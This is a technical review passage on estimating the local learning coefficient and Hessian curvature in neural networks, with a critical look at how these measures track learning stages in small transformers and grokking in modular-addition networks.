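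Furman and Lau also compared the estimates with those from a slower sampler that uses the whole dataset for every gradient and corrects for errors from the finite step size. On a small ReLU network, the two sets of estimates agreed for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This shows that using random batches had little effect on the estimates. The true LLC is unknown for that network, so the agreement does not show that either sampler was close to it.

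In another test, Furman and Lau multiplied one layer of a ReLU network by a factor and divided the next by the same factor. The estimate stayed the same over eight orders of magnitude of rescaling. But they also adjusted the sampler's step size in each layer by hand to match the rescaling, which mostly undoes it. Without this adjustment, the steps would have had to be impractically small. The result shows that an adjusted sampler can be invariant to rescaling, but it is not evidence about the standard one. *From Global to Local* (2025) found that samplers that adapt the step size for each weight, as Adam does, give better estimates on deep linear networks.

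In the polygon network, Chen and colleagues compared estimates with exact values for three solutions:

| Solution | Exact LLC | Estimate (spread over chains) |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 7.7 (0.85) |
| Pentagon with one positive bias | 8.5 | 9.9 (1.27) |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 9.0 (0.59) |

All three estimates are too high. The second is above 9, which is half the number of weights and the upper limit on the true LLC. The second and third solutions have the same true LLC, but their estimates differ by 0.9. Differences of about 1 between estimates are therefore too small to interpret in this network, even with settings chosen for each group of solutions.

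### Where the estimates go wrong

The LLC is defined only at a minimum, but researchers often want to follow it through training, when the loss still has a slope. The sampler then drifts downhill until the pull towards w* stops it, and the average loss ends up below the starting loss. Yingjia Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculates that on a loss with a constant slope g and no curvature at all, the estimate is

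−(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ

An LLC cannot be negative, but the usual estimate of it can be. Cai trained five small networks on handwritten digits and computed this estimate at every epoch. On average it was −3,161 after the first epoch, became positive after the eighth, and reached 253 at epoch 40 and 373 at epoch 100. A rise like the early one can happen because the slope of the loss is getting smaller, even if degeneracy does not change.

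Increasing γ can reduce the effect of the slope. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training with a large enough γ. On a quadratic loss, though, a larger γ also raises the threshold and brings the estimate closer to the trace.

Cai used another method, which multiplies the variance of the loss along the chain by (nβ)² and doesn't need the loss at w*. But a constant slope raises this measure by exactly the amount that it lowers the usual one. Random batches also add variance, which made up 77.5% of the total at epoch 40. After subtracting the batch variance, Cai found that the measure fell by about 87% and then rose by 28 to 39% by epoch 100. Without the correction, it fell throughout the second half of training. At epoch 40, making the radius of the region that the sampler explores eight times larger raised the corrected value from 65 to 840.

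A related problem affects networks that have only memorized their training data. The theory defines the LLC with the expected loss over the data distribution, while the estimator uses the training loss. A memorizing solution can be a minimum of the training loss without being near a minimum of the expected loss. The estimator still gives a number for such a solution, but the theorems about free energy and generalization do not apply to that number.

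The quadratic formula breaks down when eigenvalues are negative. With a threshold of 0.01, an eigenvalue of −0.005 contributes −0.5, and one of −0.009 contributes −4.5, enough to cancel the contributions of nine large positive eigenvalues. At −0.01 or below, the pull is too weak to hold the weights, and the sampler moves away until the loss is no longer quadratic. On a learning plateau near a saddle, the estimate may therefore mostly reflect the few most negative eigenvalues.

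The step size can bias the estimate in either direction. If it is too small, the chain does not have time to spread, and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, each step overshoots, and on a quadratic loss a large eigenvalue h contributes

½ / (1 − ηnβh/4)

instead of ½. This is 11% too high when ηnβh is 0.4, and grows without limit as ηnβh approaches 4, which is the stability limit of gradient descent with learning rate ηnβ/2. If the top eigenvalue rises during training while the sampler's settings stay fixed, the estimate can rise or diverge for this reason alone. Lau and colleagues call the step size the most important setting, and advise lengthening the chain until the loss stops rising. Even a slow upward drift can mean that the estimate is much too low.

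A logarithm in the volume formula causes an error that better sampling cannot remove. The LLC of x²y² is 1/2, but Cai calculated that at nβ = 10,000 even a perfect sampler gives about 0.43. With the same pull toward the minimum, nβ would have to exceed 10⁴¹ for the estimate to come within 0.01 of the correct value. In practice, step sizes that differed by a factor of 500 gave estimates from 0.30 to 0.52 for this loss.

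Finally, the chain can leave the solution it is supposed to measure. When Chen and colleagues started it at polygon solutions with a high loss, it sometimes moved to a solution with a lower loss, and the estimate became negative. Reducing the step size helped, but the step size needed varied by a factor of 100 between solutions. Chen and colleagues also discarded every chain in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the starting point. They could not tune the sampler to each solution while following a training run, because they did not know in advance which solutions the network would pass through, so they used one setting throughout. The estimates were negative at the most degenerate solutions but still ranked the solutions in the expected order.

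## Curvature and the local learning coefficient in transformers that learn in stages

Two papers report both the Hessian and the LLC throughout the same training runs, using small transformers that learn in stages. In both, the LLC curve shows the stage boundaries more clearly than any Hessian statistic does. But the researchers used the LLC curve to define those boundaries, which biases the comparison towards the LLC. Evidence that depends on neither measure shows a smaller advantage for the LLC.

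### Two transformers and their stages

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the final version of the 2024 paper on stagewise learning, covers two models. One is the two-layer language model, which has about 3.4 million weights and was trained for 50,000 steps at a constant learning rate. Its layers consist of attention heads, which let each token draw information from earlier tokens.

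The other is a transformer with 51,717 weights that learns regression. Each input contains eight pairs (x, y), where x is a list of four random numbers and y is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The coefficients of the sum change from one input to the next, so the network has to estimate them from the earlier pairs in the same input, which is called in-context learning.

To find stage boundaries, Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC at many checkpoints and drew a smooth curve through the estimates. They placed a boundary wherever the curve's slope, measured against the logarithm of the training step, was zero or nearly zero.

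| Model | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow which |
| Language | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common phrases, and the use of token positions |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Heads that attend to the previous token |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Induction |
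| Language | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | No significant change found |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | The best guess that ignores the examples |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | In-context learning |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Specialization to typical inputs |
| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Further specialization |
| Regression | 320,000–500,000 | −0.03 | +3.6 | No significant change found |

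The best-supported stage boundary in the language model's training is at step 900. Around that step, the model's predictions came closest to the actual frequencies with which one token follows another. Removing the weights that encode token position barely changed the loss before step 900 but raised it afterwards.

The stages between steps 6,500 and 17,000 look more like one gradual development. Heads that attend to the previous token strengthened throughout this period. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it, appeared after step 8,500. The two kinds of head had begun to work together before step 6,500, though neither the outputs nor the attention patterns showed it at that point.

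In the regression model, the LLC rose by about 170 over the first two stages and then fell by 56 over the next two. During the fall, many weights in the normalization layers went to zero, although training used no weight decay. The network came to read its answer from a handful of its 64 internal dimensions. Weights that serve only the unused dimensions no longer affect the output, and Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall. In a stack of linear layers, for example, if one layer's output loses a dimension and the next layer has 64 outputs, then 64 weights stop affecting the output and the LLC drops by 32. In the transformer, many weights became small without reaching zero, so the size of this effect is unclear. Falls in the LLC also challenge theory, because most accounts of stagewise learning describe networks that become steadily more complex.

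### Curvature in the regression transformer

Hoogland and colleagues also estimated the Hessian trace and the top eigenvalues of the regression model, using a batch of 1,024 inputs. Early in the second stage, the curvature and the LLC rose together. Near step 20,000 the curvature began to fall, while the LLC kept rising until step 40,000. Both then fell until about step 120,000, when the curvature began to rise again while the LLC kept falling.

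They conclude that the Hessian shows only one of the four boundaries. This is presumably the one at step 126,000, since curvature began to rise shortly before it.

Their explanation is that the largest eigenvalues dominate the trace, while the LLC also responds to finer changes in degeneracy. The LLC estimate roughly counts the eigenvalues above a threshold, which is about 1 with the settings they used for this model. If the network concentrates its computation in fewer dimensions, fewer eigenvalues exceed the threshold, but those that do can be larger. The trace then rises while the LLC falls, as happened after step 120,000.

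The learning rate is another possible cause, because it rose steadily until step 250,000 and then fell. Between steps 20,000 and 120,000 it increased between four- and sixfold, depending on its starting value. A higher learning rate lowers the limit on curvature at the edge of stability, so the fall in curvature over this period might reflect the schedule. The schedule does not directly explain the upturn near step 120,000, when the learning rate was still rising, although Adam's rescaling of the updates could have changed the limit. The LLC reached its low point at step 320,000, after the learning rate had started to fall. Repeating the runs at a constant learning rate would show which of these turning points remain.

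### The Hessian trace in the language model

The constant learning rate makes the language model a cleaner test. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) estimated the model's Hessian trace throughout training with Hutchinson's method, using 100 text samples and 50 random vectors.

The trace showed the boundaries at steps 900 and 8,500 but not the one at 6,500. After step 17,000, the LLC almost stopped rising, while the trace kept going up. The trace therefore showed the boundaries better here than in the regression model, with two of the four clear.

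Both measures can be right despite their disagreement after step 17,000. For this model, Hoogland and colleagues set nβ to about 22 and list both 100 and 200 for the pull γ, which puts the threshold between about 5 and 9. An eigenvalue that grows from 50 to 150 adds 100 to the trace, but on a quadratic loss it adds less than 0.05 to the LLC estimate. The trace can therefore keep rising as already steep directions become steeper, even if their number stays the same. The loss fell by another 0.34 in this period, so the network was still learning.

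Wang and colleagues point out that the two measures work very differently. The trace uses second derivatives at a single point, while the LLC estimate uses gradients at many nearby points. A shared measurement error is therefore unlikely to explain why the two measures agree at steps such as 900 and 8,500.

### Single attention heads

Both measures can also describe one part of a network, such as an attention head. The LLC sampler then moves only that head's weights, and the trace includes only the second derivatives with respect to those weights. With either measure, the researcher can also compute the loss on a different kind of text, such as code.

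Wang and colleagues sorted the language model's 16 heads by behaviour into two previous-token heads, one head that attends to the current token, two induction heads and 11 heads that mostly memorize common phrases. When they grouped the heads by the shape of their LLC curves, the groups matched these types.

The traces only partly separated the types of head. In the first layer, the previous-token heads stayed on a plateau until their connection to the induction heads was strongest, and the current-token head stood out by its size. In the second layer, one of the induction heads looked much like the phrase-memorizing heads. Several curves had noisy plateaus instead of clear peaks, so it was hard to tell when a head had changed.

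The two induction heads provide a test independent of the LLC-based stages. Their LLCs were nearly identical on ordinary text but differed on code, and one head's curve peaked several thousand steps after the other's. Wang and colleagues then disabled each head in turn and measured how well the model still learned in context. With one head disabled, in-context learning improved when the remaining head's LLC peaked. This is good evidence that the LLC can be used to date the development of a single component. The trace on code was too noisy to interpret, but they suspect their method may be partly responsible, because some earlier runs with less computation gave cleaner curves.

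### The Fisher trace and the Hessian rank

The Fisher information matrix describes how strongly a model's log-probabilities respond to changes in its weights, averaged over text the model generates. It equals the Hessian the model would have if its training data came from its own predictions. It has no error part and therefore no negative eigenvalues.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the trace of this matrix followed the Hessian trace but was noisier, partly because each checkpoint needs newly generated text. They dropped it because of the noise. Still, the similar shape of the two curves suggests that the error part has little influence on the Hessian trace in this model, and that shrinking errors do not account for the Hessian trace's main changes.

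The Hessian rank is more closely related to the LLC in theory, because half the rank is a lower bound on the LLC. To estimate the rank, Wang and colleagues used a degree-100 polynomial to approximate a step function that is 0 below a threshold and 1 above it. Applying the polynomial to the Hessian turns each eigenvalue into approximately 0 or 1, so the trace of the result is approximately the number of eigenvalues above the threshold.

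One version used a threshold of 500 throughout training. The polynomial had to be accurate from −1,000 to 6,000 because the largest eigenvalue reached about 5,000. The resulting curve barely changed early in training and only slightly later.

A count of eigenvalues above 500 cannot measure rank, because it treats a direction with an eigenvalue of 499 as flat. On a quadratic loss, moving the weights by 0.1 along such a direction would raise the loss by about 2.5, which is more than the loss fell in the model's first 900 steps. The count also stays at zero while all the eigenvalues are below 500, and many more of them may be below 500 early in training.

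A second problem is the polynomial's error near zero, where nearly all of the model's 3.4 million eigenvalues probably lie. If the polynomial is 0.001 there instead of 0, it adds about 3,400 to the count. The LLC estimates suggest that at most around a hundred eigenvalues are actually above 500, so the error could be much larger than the true count. This may be why the curve changed so little in proportion to its height.

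Wang and colleagues also tried a threshold that changed during training, set at 7% of the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue doubles and the others stay the same, the threshold doubles and the count can fall. The result was hard to interpret, and they call their findings on rank inconclusive. They suggest starting with a network small enough to compute every eigenvalue exactly, which seems right because it would show whether the problem lies in the estimate or in the rank itself.

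### Checking the boundaries without the LLC

Every boundary in the table is a plateau in the LLC curve, so counting how many of them also appear in the Hessian can only favour the LLC. Applying the same rule to the regression model's curvature would give boundaries near steps 20,000 and 120,000. The LLC would miss the first because it was still rising there.

The regression model's behaviour gives some support to this alternative boundary. Around step 23,000, the model stopped getting better at using the later examples in each input, although it kept improving on the early ones. Its response to extremely large inputs changed at about the same time, and weights in several normalization layers had begun to shrink. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that there may be additional substages here. The checkpoints near step 20,000 were up to about 3,000 steps apart, so the turn in curvature and the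 change in behaviour may have coincided. The turn near step 120,000 may also correspond to a change in how the model handled extreme inputs, which lasted from about step 75,000 to 130,000.

The loss curve is another independent check. In the regression model, the boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000 are clearly visible in the loss, so a researcher could find them without the LLC or the Hessian. The language model is the more useful case because its boundaries are harder to see in the loss.

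The trace completely missed only one boundary in the language model, at step 6,500, and that boundary is among the least certain. The LLC rose by about 49 before it and fell by only 1.6 after it. When Wang and colleagues measured the LLC on other kinds of text, this fall flattened out for many of them. For the others, it ran from step 5,500 to 8,000 instead of 6,500 to 8,500. They attribute these changes mostly to their sampler, for which they had raised nβ from 23 to 30. Because the boundary can move by 1,000 steps for this reason, it is a weak test of the trace.

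The slope of the loss could also have contributed to the fall. Cai's formula for a loss with a constant slope implies that a gradient of length 0.6 to 0.8 would lower the estimate by 1.6 at the language model's settings. Recording the gradient's length at each checkpoint would show whether it changed enough to matter.

The boundary at step 8,500 has better support. Wang and colleagues found that heads in the first layer stopped working independently around this time and began passing information to phrase-memorizing heads in the second layer. They confirmed the change by disabling heads and measuring the loss on sentences with nested brackets. The trace also showed this boundary.

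### How much the plateau rule decides

The exact positions of the boundaries depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, whether time or its logarithm is used, and the tolerance for calling a slope zero. In each model, the LLC changes direction at only two of the four boundaries. At the other two, it levels off and then continues in the same direction, so whether they count as boundaries depends on the tolerance.

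Measuring the slope against the logarithm of time makes the rule stricter late in training. A slope of 0.001 per step becomes 0.9 per unit of log time at step 900 but 17 at step 17,000, so the curve must be much flatter to qualify as a plateau at the later step.

Hoogland and colleagues trained five seeds of each model. All five language models had the first four stages, and three had additional boundaries in the last stage. In the regression model, the stages hardly varied between seeds. This consistency makes it unlikely that the boundaries are random noise, but without a spread in timing, the comparison between seeds is a weak test of timing.

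A one-layer language model changed its behaviour at step 900, as the two-layer model did, but its LLC curve had an extra boundary near step 400, followed by an unexplained fall. The LLC can therefore plateau without any known change in what the network does.

The researchers also looked for changes in behaviour after dividing training into stages, and they chose different measures for each stage. Most stages last thousands of steps, long enough that some measure is likely to change. A stricter test would fix the behavioural measures in advance, find when they change fastest, and compare those times with the turning points of both the LLC and the trace.

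The LLC estimates also received more tuning than the Hessian trace estimates. Hoogland and colleagues searched over the sampler's step size, temperature and strength of pull toward the checkpoint, and checked for chains that diverged, failed to settle or escaped to a better solution. They also reused the same random noise at every checkpoint to smooth the curve. Estimating the LLC throughout the language model's training took about 200 GPU hours, compared with about 6 for the training itself, although they used fewer chains for the other seeds. The trace estimator has only two settings, and Wang and colleagues found that these had little effect except on noise. Hoogland and colleagues argue that the LLC scales better than the full Hessian, but estimating the trace does not require the full Hessian.

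So far, researchers have mostly used the LLC after training has finished, to match its changes to known events. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes this use and notes that no one has yet shown that the LLC can predict a transition before it happens.

### Temporary solutions in regression transformers

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied a transition whose timing they could determine from the model's behaviour alone. They trained transformers with 2.65 million weights on a regression problem like the one above, but drew the coefficients from a fixed set of M lists, called tasks.

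A network can solve this problem in two ways. It can use ridge regression, which estimates the coefficients from the examples and works for any task. Or it can memorize the M tasks and work out which one fits the examples. This second method is more accurate on those tasks but fails on new ones.

Networks trained with up to 128 tasks ended up close to the memorizing solution, and those with 362 or more ended up close to ridge regression. Between 16 and 128 tasks, the networks first moved towards ridge regression and then away from it. Their loss on new tasks fell and then rose again, so its lowest point dates the transition without using the LLC or the Hessian. Their outputs on familiar tasks also moved towards ridge regression and then away from it.

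Carroll and colleagues explain the detour with the free-energy formula, treating ridge regression as the simpler solution and memorization as the more accurate one. Suppose the memorizing solution has a loss 0.01 lower than ridge regression but an LLC 20 higher. Ignoring its smaller terms, the formula favours ridge regression up to about 19,800 examples and memorization after that. If the loss difference is only 0.001, the switch comes at about 248,000 examples. More tasks make the loss difference smaller, so the formula predicts that the switch takes more data.

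The LLC estimates partly fit this account. Among the fully trained networks that memorized, the LLC rose with the number of tasks and passed the value for ridge regression at about the point where the detour first appeared. But beyond 32 tasks it stopped rising. Carroll and colleagues had not expected this, and it may mean these networks only partly reached the memorizing solution. The formula also predicts that memorization should eventually replace ridge regression for any finite number of tasks, yet networks with many tasks never left ridge regression. The cause could be limited capacity, too little training or a difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent.

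These estimates describe the end points of training, so they do not show whether the LLC changes when a network moves away from ridge regression. Cullen and colleagues have tracked both the LLC and the trace through training in networks that grok. Doing the same for the regression transformers, at a constant learning rate and for several numbers of tasks, would test both measures against a transition time determined without using either. The smallest eigenvalue would also be worth recording, since the trace can be positive even when some directions have negative curvature.

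## Curvature and the local learning coefficient during grokking

In grokking, validation accuracy shows when a network generalizes, so researchers can compare that time with changes in the LLC and the Hessian. *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for a small network that learns addition modulo 53. The LLC and the Hessian trace rose and fell together until the network generalized, then stopped moving together. The paper also derives formulas for the LLC of a memorizing and a generalizing solution, but these do not predict the fall in the LLC as clearly as the paper suggests.

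### The LLC and the trace over 100 seeds

The network's input is two lists of 53 entries, each with a single 1 that marks one of the numbers to add. Each of the 1,024 hidden neurons computes a weighted sum of the inputs and squares it. The 53 outputs, one per possible answer, are weighted sums of these squares. The network has 162,816 weights. In the standard setup, it trained for 100,000 epochs on 40% of the 2,809 possible sums (about 1,123 examples), with very weak weight decay. The loss was squared error, which, unlike cross-entropy, cannot flatten simply because the network's predictions become more confident.

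Cullen and colleagues computed the LLC and the Hessian trace from the training data alone. For the LLC, they ran three SGLD chains of 700 steps each and discarded the first 100 steps. For the trace, they used Hutchinson's method with 100 random vectors. Over 100 seeds, both measures peaked before the network generalized and then fell together. Once validation accuracy had levelled off, the LLC kept falling, but the trace rose.

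Up to generalization, the LLC therefore adds no information about timing to the trace, which takes less compute to estimate. Afterwards the two measures diverge. As in the regression transformer of Hoogland and colleagues, the likely reason is that fewer directions stay steep but the remaining ones get steeper. With these sampler settings, a direction counts towards the LLC estimate if its eigenvalue is well above 5/30, or about 0.17. Suppose a network has 1,000 directions with eigenvalue 1. Its trace is 1,000 and, on a quadratic loss, its LLC estimate is 429. If training then concentrates the computation in 400 directions with eigenvalue 4, the trace rises to 1,600 and the estimate falls to 192. The Lanczos algorithm could test this explanation directly, because the grokking network is small enough to follow its spectrum over many checkpoints.

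A change in weight scale could also raise the trace. Doubling a neuron's input weights and dividing its output weights by four does not change the function, because the neuron squares its input. But when the network fits its data exactly, this rescaling multiplies the output weights' contribution to the trace by 16 and cuts the input weights' contribution to a quarter. Weight decay can keep shifting the balance between input and output weights long after accuracy has levelled off.

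The LLC estimates depend heavily on the sampler's settings. When Cullen and colleagues changed only these settings for one trained network, the estimates varied by orders of magnitude. If steep and flat directions were clearly separated, the estimate would hardly change over some range of settings. Many eigenvalues therefore probably lie near the threshold, and a falling LLC could mean that many moderately steep directions became a little flatter. The chains are also short. On a quadratic loss without batch noise, a direction needs an eigenvalue of about 0.7, four times the nominal threshold, to make half its full contribution in 700 steps of this size. The paper keeps the settings fixed and compares only relative values.

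### What the formulas predict

Cullen and colleagues argue that the generalizing solution has a lower local learning coefficient (LLC) than the memorizing one. To support this, they derive the LLC of both solutions for a network with K neurons trained on addition modulo p.

The paper's analysis of the memorizing solution freezes the input weights at their random starting values, so only the output weights learn. The network is then a linear model with K fixed features, and its LLC is half its Hessian rank. The paper proves that the LLC lies between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK when K is at least 2p − 1 and much smaller than p².

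For the generalizing solution, the weights of both layers contribute to the LLC. Each neuron has 2p input weights and p output weights, and rescaling removes one direction, which leaves 3p − 1. If all K neurons are in use and sufficiently different from each other, the LLC is ½K(3p − 1).

| Quantity | Formula | Value for p = 53, K = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing solution, lower limit | ½p(2p − 1) | 2,783 |
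| Memorizing solution, upper limit | ½pK | 27,136 |
| Generalizing solution, all neurons distinct | ½K(3p − 1) | 80,896 |

If all neurons are distinct, the generalizing solution has the higher LLC, which contradicts the claimed order. The range given for the memorizing solution's LLC does not change this, because the correct value here is its upper limit. Squares of random weighted sums can together produce any pattern over the 2,809 addition problems, so 1,024 random neurons almost surely give 1,024 independent features. For the LLC to fall during grokking, the generalizing solution would have to use fewer than about 343 distinct neurons, a third of the network. The fraction is about the same at other widths, because the ratio of the two formulas is p/(3p − 1).

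The value of 80,896 is also impossible for a solution of the kind the formula describes. When a network fits its data exactly under squared error, its Hessian has at most one non-zero eigenvalue for each output value it has to match. The full table has 53 × 2,809 = 148,877 output values, and half of that is about 74,400. The formula assumes that every change in the quadratic functions the network computes alters its output on at least one input, but this is false when the inputs have only two 1s.

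The two formulas also count different weights. The formula for memorizing solutions leaves out the 108,544 input weights, although they affect the loss. Its proof also assumes that the solution fits the entire table, so it would be right on the validation examples as well. A fairer comparison would count both layers and use only the 1,123 training examples, as the estimator does. The maximum LLC is then about 29,700, and a memorizing network with 1,024 unrelated neurons is probably close to it. A generalizing solution would have a lower LLC if it used fewer than about 375 distinct neurons.

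The wave-based solutions that networks often learn could meet this condition, because there are only 26 frequencies modulo 53. If each neuron uses one frequency, its input weights combine four patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the two inputs. The squares of these combinations have at most ten independent forms, so at most 26 × 10 = 260 neurons can be distinct in the sense the theorem requires. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions can fail, and that when they do, the LLC is lower and a smaller effective width can replace K.

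In their measurements, however, the final LLC grew in proportion to the network's width, although every width eventually generalized. They conclude that a wide network is not simply a small one with spare neurons. If the number of distinct neurons were limited to 260, the LLC should grow much more slowly beyond that width, though spare neurons can still add some fourth-order terms.

The paper presents the linear growth of the final LLC with p and with K as confirmation of the theory. But ½pK and ½K(3p − 1) both grow linearly with p and with K, so this growth does not distinguish a memorizing solution from a generalizing one. The evidence that the LLC falls at generalization therefore comes mainly from the measured curves.

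### Networks that can only memorize

An earlier project, *Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition* (Panickssery and Vaintrob, 2023), provides a better comparison of the two kinds of solution. It estimated the LLC of networks trained on addition modulo p and of networks with the same architecture trained on random tables. In a random table, the answer for a and b was the same as for b and a, but there was no other rule to learn. The LLC grew linearly with p for addition and roughly quadratically for the random tables, much like the number of entries to memorize.

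Among networks with the same architecture, the memorizing ones had the higher LLC, which supports the ordering that Cullen and colleagues claim. The evidence is limited because large random tables were hard to fit. Panickssery and Vaintrob were most confident in tables of size 5 to 25, which hardly overlap with the primes they used for addition.

They also found that the LLC depended little on how many separate wave-based circuits a network had learned. For the largest prime, networks learned between four and seven circuits, but their LLCs were within about 10% of each other. They argue that a count of Hessian eigenvalues would either grow with the number of circuits or drop to zero. Larger networks had only slightly higher LLCs in their experiments, whereas Cullen and colleagues found that the LLC grew in proportion to width. The two studies used different architectures and sampler settings,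 so it is unclear how much the LLC depends on the solution and how much on the size of the network.

Panickssery and Vaintrob also measured the LLC during training on addition. To keep the sampler from moving toward lower loss, they restricted its steps to directions perpendicular to the gradient at the starting weights. They report that the estimate closely tracked the validation loss. But one reader of their post could not find the start of generalization on the curve and pointed out that the estimate was rising at that time, perhaps only because the training loss was falling. The objection is reasonable because these networks generalized early in training. Cullen and colleagues' networks had a longer delay before generalizing, and their LLC fell when they generalized.

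### Seeds, controls and rescaling

Cullen and colleagues ran their experiment with 100 seeds, so the order of events is unlikely to be an accident. A stricter timing test would plot the step at which each seed's LLC or trace peaks against the step at which that seed generalizes. The early rise in the LLC is suspect, because a shrinking loss gradient can raise the estimate by itself.

Neither measure has passed the specificity test. The random-table results show that memorizing networks can end training with a high LLC, but they don't show how the LLC changes over time in a network that could have generalized and failed to. Cullen and colleagues varied p, the width, the learning rate and the weight decay, but did not compare a run that generalized with one that never did.

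Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, each with a random 40% of the table. He computed the LLC only for the 168 networks that grokked, though the other 332 would have been good controls.

*Less is More* (2025) made such a comparison for the local dimension of a network's internal signals, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary around a given example. The network was trained on addition modulo 197, using between 10% and 50% of the table. In the runs that grokked, the average local dimension on the training examples dropped. In the two runs that did not grok, which used 10% and 15% of the table, it rose and then stayed mostly flat. Those two runs also had the least data, which might explain the difference. A comparison using Lakkapragada's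 failed runs would avoid this problem, since all 500 networks had the same amount of data.

The LLC passes the invariance test in theory, unlike the Hessian trace. Cullen and colleagues extend the proof of the LLC's invariance to coordinate changes that merge redundant weights, such as the two scales of a squaring neuron. In practice, an LLC estimate from a standard sampler can still fail the test.

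### Which solution is preferred and when training reaches it

Cullen and colleagues use the free-energy formula to explain why the generalizing solution is preferred. As with the polygon network, the formula cannot explain the delay in generalization, because the number of examples stays the same throughout a training run. They acknowledge that the theory does not describe how gradient descent reaches the preferred solution.

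Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, directly study which solution a network settles on. One of their two models has the same design as Cullen and colleagues' network. They add noise during training, continue until the weights reach a stable distribution, and calculate how that distribution depends on the number of examples, the noise and the network's width. With few examples, each neuron's weights scatter around values unrelated to the task. Past a critical number of examples, some neurons switch to values that help solve the task, and with more data all of them do.

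For modular addition, Rubin and colleagues can calculate where this transition occurs. Their theory describes the distribution after training has settled, so it does not predict how many steps a particular run needs. It also replaces sums over the training examples with averages over all inputs, which removes the gap between training and validation performance seen in simulations with finite datasets.

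Lakkapragada hypothesized that the time between memorizing and generalizing grows exponentially with the change in free energy. He drew an analogy to Arrhenius's law in chemistry, under which the time a reaction takes grows exponentially with the energy barrier it has to cross. With 1,123 examples and a training loss near zero at both points, the change in free energy is about seven times the change in the LLC.

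Across the 168 runs that grokked, the logarithm of the delay fell as the change in free energy rose, though the fit was poor. Lakkapragada considers the falling line consistent with his hypothesis, but his formula as printed implies a rising line, because the inverse temperature in the exponent would have to be positive. He may have plotted the change in free energy with the opposite sign.

Leaving out the 332 runs that didn't grok also biases the fit. Some may have needed more time, in which case the longest delays are missing. A second test, on small networks that compress their inputs, gave a line that rose or fell depending on how the transitions were detected, and Lakkapragada calls the result inconclusive.

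A deeper problem with the analogy is that the reaction rate in Arrhenius's law depends on the height of the energy barrier, not on the energy difference between the start and the end. Two reactions that release the same energy can therefore take very different times. Lakkapragada did not estimate the barrier and lists this as future work. He also mentions an unpublished comparison on sine-wave data in which a wide memorizing network had a lower LLC than a simple generalizing model, so memorizing models do not always have the higher LLC.

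### Barriers and slow movement

Whether grokking requires crossing an energy barrier may depend on the network. *Noise-driven escape from metastable phases explains grokking in deep neural networks* used a penalty on large weights to trap deep linear networks in a low-accuracy state, and they escaped only when SGD noise pushed them over a barrier. But *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025) estimated how many weight settings of a transformer have each combination of training loss and test accuracy on arithmetic tasks, and found no bottleneck between memorizing and generalizing settings. It compares memorization to glass, a liquid that cooled too fast to reach its most stable arrangement.

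Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, point out that the generalizing weight settings in that study occupy a much larger volume than the memorizing ones. If so, generalization was always the more probable outcome, and the delay comes from how the weights move during training. They measured this movement in a one-layer transformer that learned x² + y modulo 67, averaging over 20 runs. The distance the weights moved in 20 epochs fell about a hundredfold in the first 100 epochs, as the network memorized the training data, and about another hundredfold by the end of training.

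They also measured how winding the path was, using a fractal dimension that is 1 for a straight line and 2 for a random walk. After memorization, it fell to about 1, so the weights were moving slowly along a nearly straight path. This does not fit the explanation in *How to explain grokking* (2024), which attributes the delay to a random walk through weight settings with zero training loss towards a wide valley. A random walk needs about N² steps to cover a distance that directed movement covers in N, which would explain why a network that memorizes in a thousand steps takes a million to generalize, as in Power and colleagues' best-known run.

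The rule fails for the networks of Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues, which could fit their training data in 300 steps and generalize after about 7,000, far short of 90,000. Chan and colleagues' measurement is weaker evidence against it, because they used the full training set at every step and added only tiny noise. With so little randomness, the path would probably look straight over 20 epochs anyway.

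### Changing the LLC or the movement

There seems to be no published experiment that deliberately changes the LLC to see whether grokking comes earlier or later. The closest experiment by Cullen and colleagues varies the learning rate. They measure the severity of grokking as the average gap between training and validation accuracy over the run. Higher learning rates led to less severe grokking and a lower peak LLC, which they interpret as training avoiding regions with a high LLC.

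A higher learning rate also makes the weights move further at each step, so the same path would take fewer epochs and have a lower severity score even if the LLC had no effect. It can also limit curvature directly, which would lower the LLC estimate. Plotting the accuracy gap against the learning rate times the number of steps would be a simple check for the first effect. The severity score is zero for any run that ends below 95% validation accuracy, the same as for a run with no delay, so failed runs have to be excluded from the plot.

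Chan and colleagues instead intervened on the movement of the weights. Whenever the fractal dimension dropped to 1.1, they swapped the values of randomly chosen pairs of weights within each layer, about 1% of them in the setting that worked best. They rejected any swap that raised the loss above its value at the start of training. They call the method SAM-Swap, though it is unrelated to sharpness-aware minimization. The swaps substantially shortened the delay, as did large random noise.

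Swapping values leaves each layer's weight norm unchanged, so a sudden drop in the norm cannot explain the speed-up, though the norm could still change differently during the training steps that follow. The result suggests that the memorizing network is slow to leave its solution even though a better one is available, and that perturbing its weights helps it leave. Measuring the LLC before and after each swap would show whether the swaps also move the network to a more degenerate region.

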